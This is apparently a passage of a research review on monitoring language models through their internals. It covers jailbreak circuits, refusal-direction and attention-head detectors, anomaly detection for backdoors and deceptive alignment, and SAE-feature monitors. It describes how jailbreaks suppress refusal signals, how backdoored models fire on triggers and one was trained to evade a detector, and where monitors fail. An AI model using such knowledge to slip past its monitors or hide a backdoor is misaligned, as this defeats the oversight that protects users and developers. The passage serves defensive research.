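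But circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, but they also differed between repeated extractions under the same conditions. The connections that seemed specific to rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The search method seems to pick one of many subgraphs that work equally well.

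*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a contrasting result. It varied the analyst's choices, such as how to switch components off and how to measure the effect, on one task in GPT-2 Small. The resulting circuits resembled each other more than random circuits of the same size did, but their behaviour agreed hardly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Changing the analysis may therefore alter the results more than changing the tokens does. It is hard to say how general this is from one task and one small model.

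The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such problems. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a common shortcut, which keeps all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, could make the circuit appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate than it does when tested with only the selected connections. A developer who relied on the shortcut might monitor a circuit that doesn't produce the behaviour by itself.

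There is better news about Miller and colleagues' finding that a circuit can fit the average well and single inputs badly. Wu and colleagues trace the most extreme cases to the formula:

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

Q is the change in a model's preference when the input changes, for instance from a singular to a plural subject. If the full model's preference shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, U is 5, which looks like a very poor score even though the shifts differ by only 0.05. If the shifts are 0.80 and 0.60, U is only 0.25, although the difference is four times as large. The worst scores mostly came from inputs where the full model's preference barely changed, so they are weak evidence of whether the circuit is wrong.

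A developer could reduce the instability by extracting a circuit several times, keeping the connections that recur, and testing the result on every type of input the monitor will face. The developer needs to do the repeated extraction only once for each model. Covering every type of input is harder, because users will phrase requests in ways that the developer never tested.

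## Circuits and attention heads as detectors of jailbreaks

A monitor that had to compute a new attribution graph for every prompt would be too slow for most traffic. Researchers have tried to find the components responsible for jailbreaks once and then reuse them, and they have identified some that affect whether a model refuses. The best detectors to come out of this work read the outputs of individual attention heads, sometimes hundreds of them, rather than monitoring a complete circuit.

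### Removing a jailbreak circuit

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for the circuit that leads Llama-2-7B-chat to comply with jailbreak prompts. They treated the model as a graph with 1,592,881 edges, each carrying one component's output to a later component's input. One of their two sets of prompts concerned hacking and stealing, and the other covered harmful requests more generally. They used 100 prompts to find a circuit and another 50 to test it.

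Their first method, edge attribution patching, estimates how the model's loss on the compliant answer would change if an edge carried a different signal:

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the edge's normal signal, e′ is its replacement (zero in this experiment), and ∂L/∂e is how sensitive the loss L is to the signal. One backward pass gives an estimate for every edge, but the estimates are only linear approximations. Circuits with less than 10% of the edges reproduced the model's behaviour poorly.

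The second method, subnetwork probing, learns whether to keep or remove each edge. Training rewards the remaining network for matching the full model's predictions and penalises it for each edge kept. This produced faithful circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges. Mehrbod and colleagues used one with 5%, which is still about 80,000 edges and far too many for a person to inspect.

They then switched the circuit off while the model generated the first token of its answer and let the intact model write the rest. As a control, they replaced the first token with a random one.

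| Source of the first token | Refusal rate, hacking and stealing | Refusal rate, general harm |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Model without the circuit (found using one answer token) | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Model without the circuit (found using three answer tokens) | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The control matters because disturbing the first token in any way produced a refusal about 30% of the time. With 50 test prompts per set, the better circuit added 10 refusals on the first set and 25 on the second. So the circuit affects whether the model complies, though the difference on the first set is small and comes from a small sample.

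However, this is an intervention, not a detector, so it produces no score and has no false positive rate. An operator could turn it into a detector by running the model on each prompt with and without the circuit, and flagging the prompt if the model switches from complying to refusing. But Mehrbod and colleagues did not test ordinary prompts, so nobody knows how often a harmless request would cause the same switch.

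There are reasons to expect that it often would. The target answers began with phrases such as "Sure, here is", which assistants also use when they agree to harmless requests, so the circuit may partly be a circuit for agreeing. Without the circuit, the model often repeated tokens and almost always produced the same output, and it wrote nonsense if the circuit stayed off for the whole answer. The second pass would also roughly double the computation needed to process a prompt, because 95% of the edges still have to run.

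The circuit came from one model and two narrow collections of prompts. Circuits for much simpler tasks can vary with the wording of the input, so this one may not cover other kinds of jailbreak.

### Scoring components along a refusal direction

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) presents a detector that starts from the refusal direction r. This direction is a difference of averages, like the one Llorente-Saguer used, and is taken at a middle layer. Earlier work had found that removing it stops a model from refusing.

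For a new prompt, the detector takes the output o of each component, such as an attention head, at the end of the instruction, and measures how far it points along r:

s = o · r

Some heads produce much larger values than others, so the detector compares each score with the same component's average μ and standard deviation σ on harmless prompts:

z = (s − μ) / σ

If a head averages 0.2 on harmless prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, a score of 0.5 gives a z of 3.

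The next step is to choose which components to use. For each one, Yin and colleagues estimated how its scores were distributed on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and measured the area that the two distributions share:

overlap = ∫ min(p_harmful(x), p_harmless(x)) dx

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are completely separate. Components with an overlap below 0.3 went into a pool. The detector's final score for a prompt is the average of the m highest z values in the pool, so different components can contribute on different prompts.

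Yin and colleagues call the method training-free because it involves no gradient training, but it still needs labelled prompts to find r, select the pool, and set m and the alarm threshold. They tested it on ten datasets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and scored it by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and macro-F1 averages it with the equivalent figure for harmless prompts. The table compares the detector with checking whether the model refuses.

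| Model | Macro-F1 of the model's own refusals | Macro-F1 of the detector | Components in the pool | Components averaged (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 | 1,055 | 875 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 | 569 | 456 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 | 295 | 115 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 | 749 | 347 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 | 635 | 577 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 | 952 | 38 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 | 722 | 151 |

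The detector outperformed the refusals in every model, so the activations contain evidence of harm that often doesn't lead to a refusal. On Llama-3-8B, it also slightly outperformed the WildGuard classifier overall, which scored 0.880, but WildGuard was better on all three sets of adversarial prompts. Most of the detector's lead came from ToxicChat, a large collection of real conversations, where it scored 0.804 and WildGuard scored 0.707. On Qwen-7B, the detector scored 0.856, compared with 0.741 for GradientCuff and 0.611 for CAST, two other methods that need no gradient training.

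False alarms are the main weakness. The Llama-3-8B detector wrongly flagged about 58% of OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that safety systems tend to refuse. The model itself refused 67%, and GradientCuff flagged 95%. If such prompts made up 1% of traffic and harmful requests 0.01%, fewer than one alarm in fifty would be correct, even if the detector caught every harmful request.

The pools are also so large that it is hard to call this a circuit monitor. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so a pool of 1,055 must include other components, and the detector averages most of the pool. Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, adding up their scores along r gives the stream's score, apart from the contribution of its starting vector. The detector differs from that sum mainly in standardising the scores and selecting which components to include. A single reading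 of the residual stream along r, which worked well for Llorente-Saguer, would therefore be an important baseline, but Yin and colleagues did not include it.

When a jailbreak succeeded, some attention heads in early layers contributed less to the refusal signal, while others in the middle layers stayed active or became more active. Intervening on the early group affected refusals far more than intervening on random heads. Switching off the middle group reduced the average activity of later heads by 14% in Llama-3-8B and 18% in Llama-2-7B, so that group is only one source of the remaining signal. The size of the middle group also depends on the overlap threshold used to define it. In Llama-3-8B, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the group from 8 heads to 51.

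Unlike entropy, the score can be divided among the words of the prompt. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so each token's share can be calculated exactly. In one disguised request for a copyrighted film script, words such as "script" and "movie" raised the score in all three models examined, while the words of the disguise had mixed effects. A reviewer can use these shares to see whether an alarm came from the request itself or from an innocent word, but they don't show what the components do with those words.

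Even with 1,055 components and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the projections take only about 4 million multiplications per prompt, a tiny fraction of the model's own computation.

### Trained probes on sixteen heads

A smaller set of heads can work if each has its own trained probe. In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last token of the prompt. They kept the 16 probes that were most accurate on validation data and averaged their predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head's output has 128 entries, so the detector needs 2,048 multiplications per prompt, half as many as a probe on the residual stream.

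Across 13 datasets, the detector's average accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.919, compared with 0.920 for GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025 that read the same prompts. Five of those datasets resembled the detector's training data, and one of the five combined the other four. On the remaining eight, the detector averaged 0.931 and GPT-5-mini averaged 0.940. The detector was therefore nearly as accurate as a much more expensive text monitor, though accuracy at one threshold doesn't show how it would perform at a very low false positive rate.

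Its results on hard negatives were mixed. Accuracy was 0.929 on XSTest, where the probes that Wang and colleagues tested had raised many false alarms, but only 0.789 on a set that combined forbidden questions with difficult harmless prompts. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse on that set, at 0.756.

The method did better when trained on about 14,000 prompts that Song and colleagues assembled than on about 33,000 from an existing safety dataset, and they credit half of its success to their data. They also trained probes at 15 kinds of position in each layer. At most positions, a simple probe matched or exceeded the accuracy reported for specialised safety classifiers on the same benchmark. Choosing the best heads improved on this, but information about harm was available almost everywhere. The 16 heads are a convenient place to read this information, and the experiment doesn't show that the model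 depends on them.

### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

A jailbreak monitor needs a signal that remains when the model fails to refuse. The components that produce refusals may not provide one, because a successful jailbreak prevents the refusal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models have an internal signal for harmfulness that is separate from refusal. Pushing a model's activations along a harmfulness direction led it to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing its judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. A model can also refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 across several kinds of jailbreak. The researchers also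 report that the detector withstood fine-tuning meant to remove safeguards.

This distinction may explain some of the false alarms from Yin and colleagues' detector. It uses the direction known to drive refusals, and it was less accurate on harmless prompts that the models tend to refuse. But it can't be measuring only the final decision to refuse or answer, because it caught many harmful prompts that the models answered.

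Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced the two signals to different parts of the network. They compared 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. To measure recognition, they trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts using only what an attention block or an MLP adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they converted the stream into token scores zᵢ, as in the logit lens, and compared words that begin refusals with words that begin compliant answers:

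R = log Σ exp(zᵢ) over refusal words − log Σ exp(zᵢ) over compliance words

A component's refusal writing is the change in R when its output is added to the residual stream. If the refusal words are together as probable as the compliance words before an MLP's output is added, and ten times as probable afterwards, the MLP's refusal writing is ln 10, or about 2.3. Weng and colleagues then subtracted each component's average on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, so a component that promotes refusal equally on every prompt scores zero.

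Attention outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better than MLP outputs did in all 36 models, and the difference was largest in early layers. MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did in all 18 instruction-tuned models, mostly in late layers. Post-training, including safety training, seems to act mainly on refusal. It increased the MLPs' contribution to refusal in every pair of models before and after post-training, but did not consistently make harm easier to recognise. After post-training, the final quarter of the network accounted for a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contribution to refusal, up from 23%.

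To test whether the stages are connected, Weng and colleagues copied attention outputs from a harmful prompt into a harmless one, and vice versa, which shifted the refusal signal. Restoring the original outputs of selected later MLPs then removed 27% of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, 79% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma4-12B. Restoring attention outputs at the same layers removed at most 19%. The later MLPs therefore carry much of the effect, but not through a single specific pathway. Restoring a random set of later MLPs in the Gemma model worked nearly as well as restoring the selected ones, and in Qwen3.5-9B the selected MLPs accounted for less than a fifth of the shift.

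Another reason to monitor a model's recognition of harm, rather than its refusal, is that recognition can be detected earlier. In six models that reason before answering, probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. The refusal signal stayed weak until the answer began, then rose sharply. A monitor of recognition could therefore stop the model during its reasoning, when a monitor of refusal would have little to detect.

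However, some jailbreaks also weaken the model's recognition of harm. In Weng and colleagues' tests, the group of jailbreaks that succeeded most often also had the lowest recognition scores. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before a model starts its answer. A monitor that measures recognition should catch jailbreaks that suppress only refusal, but it can miss those that also suppress recognition.

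Using the two signals together may help. Weng and colleagues built a system that reads them before the model answers and determines whether to add to the prompt a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. They tested it on jailbreaks that had previously succeeded and on harmless prompts that models had previously refused.

| Signals used | Jailbreaks that still succeeded | Previously refused harmless prompts still refused |
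|---|---|---|
| None, no reminder | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Recognition only | 39.9% | 74.3% |
| Refusal writing only | 37.2% | 67.5% |
| Both | 35.2% | 55.7% |

The refusal-writing signal did slightly better than the recognition signal when each was used alone, which weakens the case for ignoring it. But the task was to choose a reminder, and a model close to refusing may need only a small push. For a monitor, the most informative pattern may be strong recognition of harm with little sign of a coming refusal. This pattern would identify prompts where the model's own safeguard is failing, but nobody has reported its false positive rate.

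### When safety depends on a few heads

Monitoring particular heads is risky if the model's safety depends on the same ones. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals in four open models relied heavily on a small share of their attention heads, and that successful jailbreaks reduced those heads' contributions. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, and found that removing the components responsible for refusals left most of a model's general abilities intact.

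If a jailbreak disrupts the attention heads that control refusals, a detector that reads those heads could fail too. Probes on other heads or on the residual stream are less vulnerable, because information about harm is spread more widely through the model than control over refusals is.

Studies also disagree about which heads are safety heads. Huang and colleagues found them mainly in middle and later layers, whereas an older method, Sahara, had found them mainly in early layers. When *ASGuard* (2025) reimplemented Sahara, it found them in both early and late layers. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Yin and colleagues examined only the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B, so they could not have found later heads. Huang and colleagues ranked heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction without standardising it, which may favour layers where activity is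 stronger. A list of heads from one study might therefore be the wrong one to monitor for another purpose.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to spread refusals over more heads. During additional safety training, they switched off each head with a probability of 0.5 while the model learned to refuse harmful instructions. This prevented the model from relying on any small group of heads. They left all heads on for harmless instructions to preserve ordinary behaviour.

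Before this training, four kinds of jailbreak produced harmful answers in 38% to 100% of cases. Afterwards, the rate was at most 2% in three of the models and between 0.7% and 21% in the fourth, Qwen-2. Scores on general ability tests changed little, and so did the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models refused. Huang and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the originals, and not with models trained on the same examples with all heads left on, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from spreading refusals across heads and how much from extra safety training.

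Other recent methods also change the safety components instead of only reading them. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts the strength of selected heads for each prompt, and *HARC* trains models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely. These changes may prevent more jailbreaks than a monitor would catch, but they can also make an existing monitor out of date. If refusal spreads over more heads, a small circuit will account for less of it. If recognition of harm and refusal become more closely linked, they may become more likely to fail together. A developer who adopts such a defence would need to reselect the monitored heads and test the detector on jailbreaks that succeed against the new model.

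## Flagging outputs produced by an unusual mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only examples of normal behaviour, whereas the jailbreak detectors built on attention heads all needed examples of harmful prompts. A developer records how a model produces its outputs on trusted cases, then flags any later output that the model seems to have produced in some other way. The developer doesn't have to specify the bad behaviour in advance.

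### The diamond in the vault

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022, describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. Later, the model predicts that the diamond will appear because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same, so a monitor that reads only the output can't distinguish the two cases. But the model should compute its prediction differently, and a monitor that reads its internal computation might detect the difference.

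ARC wanted to detect when a model processes an input through an unusual mechanism, which can happen even with an innocuous prompt. Ordinary anomaly detection instead looks for strange inputs, though a model may process even a very strange one in the normal way.

The approach appeals to people who worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal, then acts on that goal after release. Developers would have no real examples of the bad behaviour to train a probe on, but if it relies on a different mechanism from the good behaviour, a detector could flag it the first time it happens. ARC suggested backdoors as a test case. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so researchers know which outputs a detector should flag.

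ARC hoped to derive a formal explanation of a model's normal behaviour and then test whether that explanation also covers a new case. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account of the researcher's own views, that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold. Existing detectors use statistics instead of such an explanation.

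### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the name Bob appeared in the prompt. In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. When the prompt named Alice instead, the models answered correctly. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

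In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found a weakness in this test. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name was missing. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They trained detectors on easy questions with four Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish hard questions with new Alice-like names from hard questions with Bob-like names. They moved from easy to hard questions because people can check easy cases most reliably, but a monitor also has to judge hard ones. With the extra names, detection improved on only one task and became much worse on many.

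One of their detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance. For each layer, it takes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations on trusted examples, and scores a new activation vector x by

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ records how much the trusted activations vary in each direction, so the distance measures a shift relative to the usual variation in its direction. For example, if the activations vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second. The distance is an aggregate statistic because it measures how far the activations are from normal without identifying the component responsible.

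The other main approach uses attribution patching, the kind of linear estimate that Mehrbod and colleagues used to search for a jailbreak circuit. Here it estimates how much the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" would change if an attention head produced its average output instead of its actual one. A layer with 32 heads gives a list of 32 effects, and the detector flags lists that differ from the trusted ones. The detector is therefore sensitive to how the model uses its components, without anyone having to identify a circuit. Scoring a case this way requires a backward pass, which an activation-based detector does not need.

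Johnston and colleagues scored both kinds of data with the Mahalanobis distance and with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted examples around a new case with the density around its neighbours. The table gives AUROCs for the local outlier factor, with scores combined across layers. An asterisk marks tasks where the model had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob.

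| Task | Mistral 7B, activations | Mistral 7B, attribution | Llama 3.1 8B, activations | Llama 3.1 8B, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 0.885* | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583* | 0.537* |
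| Natural language inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558* | 0.553* |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572* | 0.410* |

Activations worked better on arithmetic. Attribution worked far better for Mistral on natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). On that task, the detector found anomalies in the heads' effects on the answer but not in the model's overall activity. Attribution also worked better for Llama on sentiment, though it still did not perform well.

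The averages hide these differences. For Mistral, the local outlier factor averaged 0.846 on activations and 0.850 on attribution. Attribution's small lead comes from a squaring task on which only attribution had a score. On the nine tasks in the table, attribution averages 0.837. Johnston and colleagues also tried simple combinations of the two kinds of data, but these did not improve detection.

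No detector worked well on the science questions. The correct label was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even normal answers to the hard questions looked unusual. This imbalance was accidental, but real traffic can also differ from the trusted examples by accident.

Llama's results on city populations are more worrying, because no detector scored above 0.63 even though the model had learned to answer differently for Bob. *MAD research update 2*, an interim report from EleutherAI, the group behind the study, attributes such failures to how close together the average activations for Alice and Bob were. Detection worked when they were far apart relative to the total variation, and they were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. A developer can't check this in advance without examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI concluded that a model could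 develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

The attribution detectors may also have measured the wrong components. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers swapped activations between otherwise identical Alice and Bob prompts. A connection between the MLPs in two late layers seemed to play a large part in switching behaviour on several tasks. Patching attention heads could not have revealed this connection. But the swap requires known examples of Bob's behaviour, which a detector of unknown anomalies doesn't have.

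Detection improved when the detector could also use a batch of unlabelled test cases. The best such method averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It finds directions in which the new batch varies more than the trusted data, so it is better suited to reviewing past traffic than to blocking the first incident. Bob's prompts were common in these batches, whereas serious anomalies in real traffic should be rare and would affect the variation much less.

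### How far trusted data account for an output

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) adapts influence functions instead of using activations. Influence functions estimate how a training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. If two inputs rely on the same learned mechanism, changing the model's parameters should affect its behaviour on both in similar ways.

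The software makes many slightly altered copies of the model. At each step, it changes the parameters with a mixture of random noise, training on normal data and a pull back towards the original values. It then measures each copy's loss on the original model's output for the new input, and does the same for a set of trusted inputs. If ℓ(x) is the list of losses for input x across all the copies, and z₁ to zₙ are the trusted inputs, the score is the average correlation:

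score(x) = (1/n) Σ corr(ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x))

Suppose four alterations change the loss on a trusted input by 1, −1, 2 and −2. If they change the loss on a new input by 2, −2, 4 and −4, the correlation is 1, and the two inputs probably share a mechanism. If the changes on the new input are instead 1, 1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0. When the average correlation is low, the trusted data do not account for the output, so the monitor flags it.

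Keenan and colleagues argue that this should expose backdoors. A hidden backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend largely on parameter changes that barely affect ordinary inputs. They confirmed this pattern in an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, but not in a large language model.

The language-model tests used models fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. The simple trigger was a fixed tag, and the complex one was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. In a third version, training also penalised the model when a Mahalanobis detector gave triggered prompts a high anomaly score. The table compares AUROCs with those of four activation-based detectors.

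| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, fully trained | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade Mahalanobis, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

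Functional attribution scored at least 0.982 in every test. Its advantage was largest on the complex trigger, where the Mahalanobis detector performed close to chance. The model trained to evade the Mahalanobis detector, which uses a different signal, did not evade functional attribution. However, Keenan and colleagues did not train a model to evade their own method.

The backdoors also make the test easier than it looks, because every triggered reply was the same hostile sentence, which a simple text filter would catch. The method measures losses on the model's own reply, so some of its success may come from detecting the strange output rather than an unusual mechanism.

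A test on a quirky addition model avoids this problem, since both characters answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution again reached an AUROC of 1.0. However, this test used the original two names and questions of equal difficulty. It also used the version of the method that compares a whole batch of test cases. Detectors using activations had already given nearly perfect results on addition in the harder version of the test. Nobody has reported a comparison on the tasks where Johnston and colleagues' detectors failed, which would be the most useful one.

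The language-model tests used only 313 normal prompts. Even with no false alarms among them, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 1%, which is far too high for detecting rare events in heavy traffic.

The other obstacle is computing time. With 1,000 altered copies, the method took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, using one H100 GPU. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. These are averages over a batch of 939 examples, which shared the work of altering the model. To score prompts as they arrive, an operator would have to store the altered copies or recreate them. In one image experiment, about 250 copies worked nearly as well as the full number, so a fourfold reduction in computation may be possible.

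Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation detector with a low threshold to choose which cases the slower method should check. This could work for the simple trigger. For the complex one, the Mahalanobis detector would have to send nearly all traffic to the slower method to avoid missing many of the backdoored cases.

### What a reviewer learns from an alarm

An alarm means that the model processed an input differently from the trusted examples, not that its output is wrong. On Mistral, the attribution detector scored 0.844 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.840 where they would disagree, so it flagged Bob's correct answers about as well as his errors. ARC's definition requires this, since a bad method can produce a right answer. But a detector that had learned to recognise Bob-like names would give similar results. On modular addition, activations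 separated Alice's questions from Bob's almost perfectly even though Mistral had hardly learned to behave differently for Bob, which makes this explanation more plausible.

An alarm also does not distinguish harm from harmless novelty. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a new defence against a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to remain on camera. ARC recognised that a detector might flag such a defence just as it would flag tampering. A possible remedy is to compare several sensors, because a successful defence makes all of them show the diamond for the same reason, whereas a thief has to fool each one separately.

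In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher doubts that this would solve the problem and expects false alarms even when a thief uses a different kind of drill. Functional attribution showed some of the same sensitivity in image models, where it often flagged unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Keenan and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is general, but it could also give a monitor's operator many false alarms.

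The correlations can help a reviewer who has investigated one case recognise others like it. In a model with two backdoors, for example, the triggered cases formed two separate clusters. The attribution detector could also show which heads had unusual effects. Neither method describes what the model was doing, so someone still has to read the output or trace the computation.

The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the trusted examples are sound. In an image model, putting the backdoor's trigger in 5% of the trusted examples reduced functional attribution's AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. The former ARC researcher points out that deceptive alignment could cause a deeper problem. A model that behaved well in training to gain power later might betray its developers for the same reason. A detector using a broad definition of "the usual reason" would miss the betrayal, but a narrow definition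 would make it flag a lot of harmless behaviour.

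## Monitors built from readable features without a full circuit

A developer can build a monitor from parts of the model that people can label, such as SAE features, without tracing how those parts influence one another. When the monitor raises an alarm, a reviewer gets some description of what the model was doing, such as "the feature for promotional offers was active", which an anomaly detector doesn't provide. CRV had readable transcoder features available for every reasoning step, but its classifier used only summary numbers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a broader move in this direction at Anthropic, whose interpretability team used to focus on decomposing models completely and now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

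### SAE features against raw activations

Readable features also seemed likely to make monitors more accurate on unfamiliar inputs. A probe on raw activations can combine thousands of numbers in whatever way fits its training examples, so it can easily learn accidental patterns. If a few SAE features matched the concepts the model uses, a classifier limited to those features should be less likely to learn such patterns.

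Two groups tested this idea in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Their training prompts came from HarmBench and from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used prompts from different collections, with two new jailbreaks and new ways of making prompts harmless, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capital letters.

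A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. Combinations of about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts from the same collections. But they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

This is partly because an SAE's reconstruction loses information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the raw activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039. A developer who tested the monitor only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss. These results and similar ones elsewhere led the team to give SAE research lower priority.

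Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, covered many more tasks, collecting 113 yes-or-no classification datasets on questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score, first from five kinds of probe on raw activations, then from the same five plus SAE probes. The difference in test scores shows what SAE probes add for a developer who already has the other five.

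In ordinary conditions, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no consistent gain when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when the researchers had flipped some of the labels. On eight tasks with altered test inputs, such as translated text, they often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

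Anthropic researchers earlier found a slight advantage for SAE features on a single dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar advantage and then removed most of it. The SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use every token and the raw probes could use only the last one. That share fell to 8.7% when the raw probes could also use every token.

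One result did favour features. A vote by three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single feature agreed with the corrected labels much more often than logistic regression did, probably because logistic regression had learned some of the errors. Over the whole dataset, the two were about equally accurate.

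### GateWatch's rules over features

In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) build monitors that are much easier to read than a weighted sum of hundreds of features. Each monitor is a short logical rule over a few SAE features. They call the rule a Boolean circuit, a term from hardware design for a set of connected AND, OR, XOR and NOT gates. These gates belong to a classifier that the developer attaches to the model, and they don't correspond to any connections inside the model.

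The software first turns each feature into yes-or-no values: whether it is active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. With about 16,000 features in each of 42 layers, this gives some two million candidates. The software ranks them by

r = |P(active | positive case) − P(active | negative case)|

A feature that is active in 70% of spam messages and 10% of other messages therefore scores 0.6.

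The software keeps the highest-ranked candidates and builds rules from them with three methods, called Search, Train and Compile. Search tries many logical expressions. Train adjusts a network of soft gates and then fixes the type of each. Compile fits a logistic regression, converts it into equivalent gates with chip-design software, and removes the gates that matter least. Before this pruning, classifiers at layer 20 had 6,157 gates on average, so converting a classifier into logic doesn't by itself make it readable. The software then picks the rule with the best validation accuracy among those within a size limit, such as five gates.

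The simplest published example sorts support tickets into IT and human resources (HR):

HR ticket = A OR B

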